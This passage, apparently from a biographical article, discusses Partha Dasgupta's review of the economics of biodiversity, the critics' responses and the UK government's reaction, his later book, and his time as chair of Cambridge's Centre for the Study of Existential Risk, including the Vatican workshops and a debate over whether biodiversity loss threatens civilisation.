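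One of his three groups of recommendations aims to bring demand into balance with supply. Food production destroys more biodiversity on land than anything else, so he wants less waste and farming that uses less land and fewer harmful chemicals. He also calls for more protected areas and more spending on family planning. When nobody knows how close an ecosystem is to collapse, he often prefers limits on quantity to taxes. A quota or a closed area limits the total catch of fish directly, whereas a tax makes each boat's catch more expensive but leaves the total uncertain.

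Dasgupta also argues that governments should change how they measure economic success. He would keep GDP for managing the economy from year to year. To judge whether development can last, he wants governments to include natural capital in the national accounts and work towards measuring inclusive wealth.

The remaining recommendations concern institutions, above all finance and education. Dasgupta argued that central banks should study the financial risks of damaged ecosystems, and that companies should disclose how much they depend on nature and harm it. He also wanted schools to teach children about the natural world, partly because much damage, such as the loss of life in soils, is invisible and hard to trace to anyone, so institutions cannot prevent it unless individuals restrain themselves. He proposed charging ships and fishing fleets for using the oceans beyond national waters. The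 money could help pay countries to conserve rainforests on which everyone relies.

### Is it a mistake to put a price on nature?

The ecological economist Clive Spash and his co-author Frédéric Hache (2021) reject the Review's whole approach in *The Dasgupta Review deconstructed*. They call the Review the latest attempt to justify the "financialisation" of nature, which broadly means turning nature into assets for financial markets. They argue that Dasgupta presents biodiversity loss as a problem of asset management and population size to avoid questioning economic growth. *The Economics of Biodiversity*, a further critique from Spash's university in Vienna, adds that Dasgupta treats deep ignorance about ecosystems as risks with known probabilities, and reduces everything qualitative to quantities.

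Their charge about growth is hard to reconcile with the full Review, in which Dasgupta argues that world output cannot grow indefinitely. He also criticises economists and climate negotiators for not questioning whether continual growth is desirable.

On prices, Dasgupta replied that he had deliberately confined most of the analysis to nature's usefulness to people. He wanted to show that even on this narrow view people were doing themselves great harm, without having to settle what nature is worth in itself. The Review discusses sacredness and the moral standing of nature, but only in a few pages. He also points out that accounting prices can express an absolute prohibition, as when laws protecting endangered species in effect give those species unlimited value.

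This is a good defence of accounting prices, because estimating what a forest contributes does not require anyone to sell it. It is a weaker defence of the proposals on finance, because Dasgupta wants private investors to put money into natural assets, and they will care most about the services that earn a return. The complaint about uncertainty also has some merit, although his preference for quotas and protected areas partly answers it, since neither requires a price.

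Another critique, the Green Economy Coalition's *Economics versus biodiversity*, objects to the Review's scheme for valuing nature in money but finds many good policy suggestions that do not derive from it. Most of Dasgupta's case for protected areas, for example, does not depend on agreement about the price of a wetland.

### Does growth have a limit?

Environmental economists were closer to Dasgupta's methods. In *Reflections on the Dasgupta Review on the Economics of Biodiversity*, Groom and Turk (2021) describe his diagnosis as orthodox, since he reasons in terms of externalities, asset returns and accounting prices and recommends the policies that follow from them. But they find the Review's central claim, that the economy is embedded in the environment and that growth is limited, unorthodox.

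The Impact Inequality implies that limit only if efficiency, α, has a ceiling. When demand equals supply, world output is Ny = α × G(S), and a finite planet puts a ceiling on G but not necessarily on α. If people could double α every fifty years for ever, GDP could double at the same rate without taking anything more from nature. Dasgupta's case therefore depends on his view that production will always need some of nature's maintenance and regulating services, and that nothing people make can fully replace them.

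That is a strong reason to expect a ceiling eventually, but it does not show how close the ceiling is. Dasgupta has called the Review's model of long-run growth a prototype and said that economists still have to estimate its parameters.

### What did the government do?

The UK government responded on 14 June 2021. It agreed with the review's central conclusion that nature sustains economies, livelihoods and well-being, according to its *Government commits to ‘nature-positive’ future in response to Dasgupta review*. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2021), it committed to leaving the environment in a better state and reversing global biodiversity loss by 2030.

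The clearest change in law concerned biodiversity net gain, a rule that developers in England must leave habitats in a better state than they found them. Hammond had announced the rule in the same Spring Statement, and it was already in the Environment Bill, so it did not come from the Review. CIEEM's *Treasury Commits to Nature-Positive Future in Response to Dasgupta Review* reported the government's new promise to extend it to nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as power stations and major roads. Parliament included the extension in the Environment Act later that year.

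The rule has been slow to take effect. In February 2024 it began requiring a 10% gain from most large developments. In 2025 the government was still consulting on how to apply it to major infrastructure, with a start planned for May 2026. In December 2025 the government said it would exempt sites smaller than 0.2 hectares.

The government also promised to work with the Office for National Statistics to bring nature into the national accounts, to improve its guidance to policymakers and to include biodiversity in its green borrowing plans, according to IHBC's *Government commits to ‘nature-positive’ future in response to Dasgupta review*. Much of this continued earlier work. The statistics office had published natural capital accounts for years, and the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, already covered natural capital. The statistics office has since also published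 estimates of inclusive wealth, which is close to what Dasgupta recommended, but GDP remains the headline measure. He did not expect statisticians to produce full inclusive wealth accounts, and thought even a regular record of whether each ecosystem was getting better or worse would be valuable.

Green Alliance (2021), an environmental think tank, thought the response might mark a transformation in the Treasury's thinking but fell far short of the Review's ambition. It complained that the Chancellor, by then Rishi Sunak, had stayed silent on the subject. In a later briefing, it noted little new investment in nature.

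### The proposals that officials would not take up

In 2022 Dasgupta looked back on more than 150 events at which he had discussed the Review. Its idea of inclusive wealth had attracted the most attention. The plan to charge for use of the oceans and pay to protect the rainforests had little support among national and international officials, who told him that the world was unwilling to take on so large a project.

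In November 2025, Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a fund to pay countries for keeping their rainforests standing. The fund resembles half of Dasgupta's proposal, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it, because countries had been negotiating payments for forests since the 2000s.

He met the most resistance over population. In the Review he argues that couples' wishes depend on what their neighbours do. A couple may want five children if everyone else in their village has five, but only two if everyone else has two. Both situations can be stable, so a village can stay at five even though every family would be happier if all had two. Family-planning programmes that involve the whole community can help it move from five to two without coercion. Dasgupta gives Bangladesh as an example and contrasts it with Pakistan, where fertility has stayed higher. He cites UN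 projections that Bangladesh's population will grow from about 165 million to 175 million, and Pakistan's from about 225 million to 350 million.

Some critics accused Dasgupta of making population a scapegoat for damage that rich consumers cause. He accepts that sub-Saharan Africa, with 3–4% of world GDP, is not responsible for the global overshoot. He worries that rapid population growth there will harm Africans themselves by putting more pressure on local ecosystems. By his figures, some 200 million women in the region lack the family planning and reproductive health services they need.

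Governments did not act on this part of the Review. Dasgupta says the British government cut its aid for family planning by 85% soon after he recommended increasing it. In May 2022, he was due to give a recorded keynote lecture at a trade conference in Accra. A few days before the conference, he discovered that the organisers had erased his closing remarks on Africa's population, and he and the organisers agreed to cancel the lecture.

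### *On Natural Capital*

Dasgupta then rewrote the argument for general readers in *On Natural Capital: The Value of the World Around Us*. Ebury published the book in Britain on 24 July 2025, according to the London Review Bookshop, and an American edition followed in January 2026. In December 2025 he lectured on the same subject in Kathmandu for the 25th anniversary of SANDEE, the network he and Mäler had helped to found. He later turned the lecture into a paper, in which he says that teaching at SANDEE's yearly workshops sharpened his understanding of natural capital.

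Paul Ehrlich, a long-standing friend and co-author of Dasgupta, called *On Natural Capital* the best economics book for a general reader since Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, and the publisher used the remark as advertising. Kate Barker, an economist who works for a large British pension scheme, gave a more independent judgement. Barker (2026) thought that Dasgupta had made the Review accessible and urgent, at least for readers willing to "work hard" with him, and that many economists would learn from the book too. She also found it provocative for people deciding how to take account of biodiversity in their investments.

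British Wildlife's reviewer called *On Natural Capital* a "discursive textbook" and found its timing both apt and exasperating, because governments had missed their climate and nature targets in the four years after the Review.

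## How did Dasgupta come to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and what did he do there?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would count, and so would a nuclear war if the survivors could never rebuild. CSER, the Cambridge centre whose management committee Dasgupta chaired, studies such risks and looks for ways to reduce them.

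The centre concentrates on dangers that people create. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director at the time, explained in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that natural disasters on this scale are very rare, while nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, advanced AI and the rapid destruction of ecosystems are all recent. The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs struck about 65 million years ago, and by his account a volcanic eruption last came close to wiping out humans 70,000 years ago.

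CSER began with a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011 between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They approached Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written a book on existential risk almost a decade earlier, and the three founded the centre in November 2012. At an anniversary panel described by CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled that one founder had wanted close links with the British government, another had wanted the topic to have more impact in the world, and the third had wanted deep academic research. Tallinn also thought that the field lacked money, talented researchers and a reputation. An economist of Dasgupta's standing could help with its reputation.

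### A failed grant application

The founders announced CSER before it had premises or long-term funding. In January 2013 they applied jointly with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to the European Research Council for funding for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The application gave them a chance to recruit more senior academics, and Dasgupta became a co-principal investigator alongside Price, Rees and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His colleagues valued his knowledge of sustainability, ethics between generations and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one decision.

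His ethics did not fit the field perfectly. Bostrom and others have argued that extinction would be especially terrible because it would prevent a vast number of future lives, whereas Dasgupta gives less weight to people who might never be born. But someone can want to protect people already alive without giving full weight to possible people.

The application passed the first two rounds. CSER later reported that the assessors had ranked it highly but did not select it in the final round. The applicants had always considered it a long shot because they were asking for a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. A similar bid to a British research council also failed that year. Tallinn's donation and gifts from two further sponsors kept the centre going. A larger project began in October 2015 with a three-year grant to Price, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation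 describes in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Ó hÉigeartaigh named Dasgupta as one of two advisers who had guided that project on biodiversity loss.

None of the sources cited here quotes Dasgupta or Rees on why Dasgupta joined. He did not mention CSER in Church Times' *Partha Sarathi Dasgupta, Emeritus Professor of Economics* (2021), an interview about his life and work. He said there that his job as a social scientist was to understand and report his findings, "not to make predictions", and that he was given to neither pessimistic nor optimistic moods. That attitude is unusual in existential risk research, where much of the work involves forecasting disasters. The most likely explanation is that a Cambridge colleague's new centre wanted expertise on future generations, which he had spent his career acquiring.

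### Chairman, not founder

Dasgupta's curriculum vitae lists him as chairman of CSER's management committee from 2014 to 2022, and lists no founding role. Another account gives the dates as 2012 to 2020, and *Professor Sir Partha Dasgupta*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, calls him a co-founder.

CSER, which is best placed to know its founders, names only Price, Rees and Tallinn. So does *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a University of Cambridge article for donors. Dasgupta is probably called a co-founder because of his early part in the grant application. His curriculum vitae is the better source for the dates, because he wrote it himself and it goes up to the end of his term. CSER still called him chair in December 2021, so his term did not end in 2020. He is also unlikely to have started in 2012, when CSER was still little more than an announcement.

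CSER's staff have called Dasgupta chair of the management committee, chair of the management board and "Chair of CSER", apparently all for the same post. The role was supervisory. The executive director ran the centre, and staff reported to the board about every six months on their research, policy advice, recruitment and events. In the 2019 report, CSER described Dasgupta's own contributions as concerning biodiversity and population.

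Other people did the centre's work on AI. Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit the technology. The sources cited here contain no statement by Dasgupta about AI.

### Two workshops at the Vatican

Dasgupta's most visible work while he was chair took place in Rome. He was a member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a body of scholars attached to the Vatican, from 1997 to 2020. Unusually for a papal adviser, he told the Church Times that he does not pray because he has no one to pray to. But he also said that nature seemed to him to be where people have transcendent experiences, and that he had had them himself in the wetlands of Kakadu National Park in Australia.

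In May 2014 he helped to organise a workshop called "Sustainable Humanity, Sustainable Nature: Our Responsibility", which brought together the social sciences academy and its sister academy for the natural sciences. Rees also took part, with a paper on CSER's own subject, *Existential Risks*. In it he recalled that H. G. Wells had warned of global disaster as early as 1902.

*Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to a national assessment of research, makes the fullest claims for the workshop's influence. It says that Dasgupta spoke to Pope Francis after the workshop and suggested that the Pope speak publicly about climate change and ask people to take better care of the Earth. The Vatican published a report from the workshop in April 2015, and Dasgupta was one of its four corresponding authors. Cambridge says that the report "partly informed" *Laudato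 si'*, the Pope's May 2015 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on care for the environment.

This claim is modest and plausible, but Cambridge had a reason to emphasize the connection, since universities receive public money based partly on such case studies. The report also appeared only a month before the encyclical, probably too late to shape much of the text. If Dasgupta and his colleagues influenced the Pope, they more likely did so at the workshop or in conversation.

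It is also hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to CSER. Dasgupta had been a member of the academy for fifteen years before the centre existed, and he became the centre's chair only in the year of the workshop. Cambridge links CSER to the workshop by describing the workshop as an example of structured expert elicitation, one of the centre's specialities. Researchers use this method when data are too scarce to forecast a risk, and they question experts in a way that limits the effect of any one person's bias. The case study does not explain how the workshop did this.

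The second workshop, on biological extinction, ran from 27 February to 1 March 2017. CSER's *Biological Extinction (Invite only workshop)* records that both academies sponsored it. Dasgupta, again one of the organisers, opened with the workshop's goals, presented its conclusions, and gave a talk on why the world is in a sixth mass extinction and what this means for humanity. In each of the five earlier mass extinctions, a large share of the world's species died out.

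CSER's *Biological Extinction Workshop at the Vatican* (2017) reproduces Dasgupta's remarks to the Guardian, in which he said that the setting was symbolic. He thought that "the ancient hostility between science and the church" had ended, at least on protecting the services that the Earth provides. He also wanted to put extinction in a social context, so the meetings included social scientists and humanities scholars as well as biologists.

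The workshop led to a book, *Biological Extinction* (2019), which Dasgupta edited. Its contributors include archaeologists, demographers and architects as well as biologists and economists. The University of Cambridge describes its theme as the permanent loss of working parts of the planet's life support system, and says that recognising our dependence on that system could lead to a new ethic of coexistence with other species. Dasgupta also published *Time and the Generations* that year, and together the books covered the subjects that had brought him to CSER.

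### Could the loss of species end civilisation?

When the Treasury chose Dasgupta to lead its review in March 2019, CSER explained the link between biodiversity and human extinction in *Prof. Dasgupta to lead UK Govt Review of the Economics of Biodiversity* (2019). The centre argued that people rely on ecosystems for food, water and energy, and that an ecosystem can absorb much damage and then change suddenly once it passes a tipping point. If that happened on a large enough scale, the consequences for societies could be catastrophic. Environmental change accompanied many historical collapses, but CSER acknowledged that nobody knows how likely such events are or how much harm they would do.

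Ó hÉigeartaigh has illustrated the idea with a comparison from a lecture by Dasgupta's friend Paul Ehrlich, who likened losing species to taking rivets out of an aeroplane. Nothing happens after the first or second, but at some point a wing falls off.

Soon after the Treasury's announcement, CSER posted its half-yearly report online and listed the appointment among its highlights. A reader asked how this related to existential risk, and a member of staff answered that biodiversity loss was "a contributor". A critic replied that the risk was probably negligible, for several reasons.

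One of the critic's arguments came from the fossil record. In the Eocene, a warm period that began about 56 million years ago, the world had thousands fewer genera (groups of closely related species) than it has now. The critic estimated that humans had driven about 1% of species extinct, and that at present rates it would take at least another 200 years to bring diversity down to Eocene levels. Yet thousands of new species appeared and flourished in the Eocene. The critic asked why people, who are far more numerous and can plan, could not survive in such a world.

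This is a good argument against the idea that humans need today's number of species to survive. It is weaker against the idea that losing species quickly is dangerous. Eocene ecosystems had had millions of years to adjust, and no Eocene animals depended on harvests that feed eight billion people. A civilisation could also collapse in conditions comfortable for many mammals.

The critic also argued that ecosystems usually deteriorate gradually, which gives people time to notice and correct the damage, and that most of nature's services are local. Polynesian settlers wiped out many species in Hawaii with almost no effect on ecosystems elsewhere, and other regions can learn from such mistakes. This argument is convincing for pollination or soil, but less so for the processes that most concern Dasgupta. A rainforest stores carbon for the whole world, and people in other countries cannot protect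 themselves from its loss by looking after their own woods.

The critic's best evidence came from a paper by Kareiva and Carranza that the staff member had cited in CSER's support. They had presented it at one of the centre's conferences. They found little evidence that the number of species was falling locally, because newcomers often replace the species that disappear. They could imagine that losing 90% of the world's species would be apocalyptic, but nobody was predicting that. They thought losing half was plausible, but could not see how it would end civilisation if local species numbers stayed fairly stable.

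CSER's co-director conceded much of this. He said the centre had no official position and that he knew of nobody who believed, on current evidence, that biodiversity loss would directly cause human extinction. He leaned towards Kareiva and Carranza's view himself. He also agreed that evidence of sudden ecosystem shifts was very limited, and said a project to review it had struggled to find enough.

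The remaining, more cautious argument was that biodiversity loss could interact with climate change and growing resource use, and that it was unclear how bad the worst plausible outcome would be. His colleague likewise called biodiversity loss a possible "risk factor", something that could make other disasters worse or leave societies less able to recover from them. The critic answered that the same could be said of almost any political or economic problem, and that he had seen no evidence that biodiversity loss was among the most important. Neither side could settle this, because nobody had measured how much biodiversity loss adds to other risks.

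The co-director did not think biodiversity should be a top priority for people trying to prevent existential catastrophes. Biodiversity took up a small part of CSER's resources, and he considered this appropriate. A professor without grant funding, apparently Dasgupta, was doing the leading work on it.

The critic still worried that, because politicians pay little attention to existential risk, an influential economist who talked to them about biodiversity might distract them from greater dangers. The co-director replied that governments could care about both. The Treasury had already chosen the problem Dasgupta was working on, and he was not presenting it as a threat of extinction. The co-director added that Dasgupta's good work on it would make ministers more willing to listen to a field that many had considered flaky.

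The co-director was right about the framing, since the Review made its case through the decline of natural capital. It is much harder to establish whether Dasgupta's reputation made ministers readier to listen to CSER on other risks. Rees, at least, continued to treat biodiversity as part of the centre's subject. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), he wrote that biodiversity loss, like climate change, could have graver consequences than a pandemic later this century.
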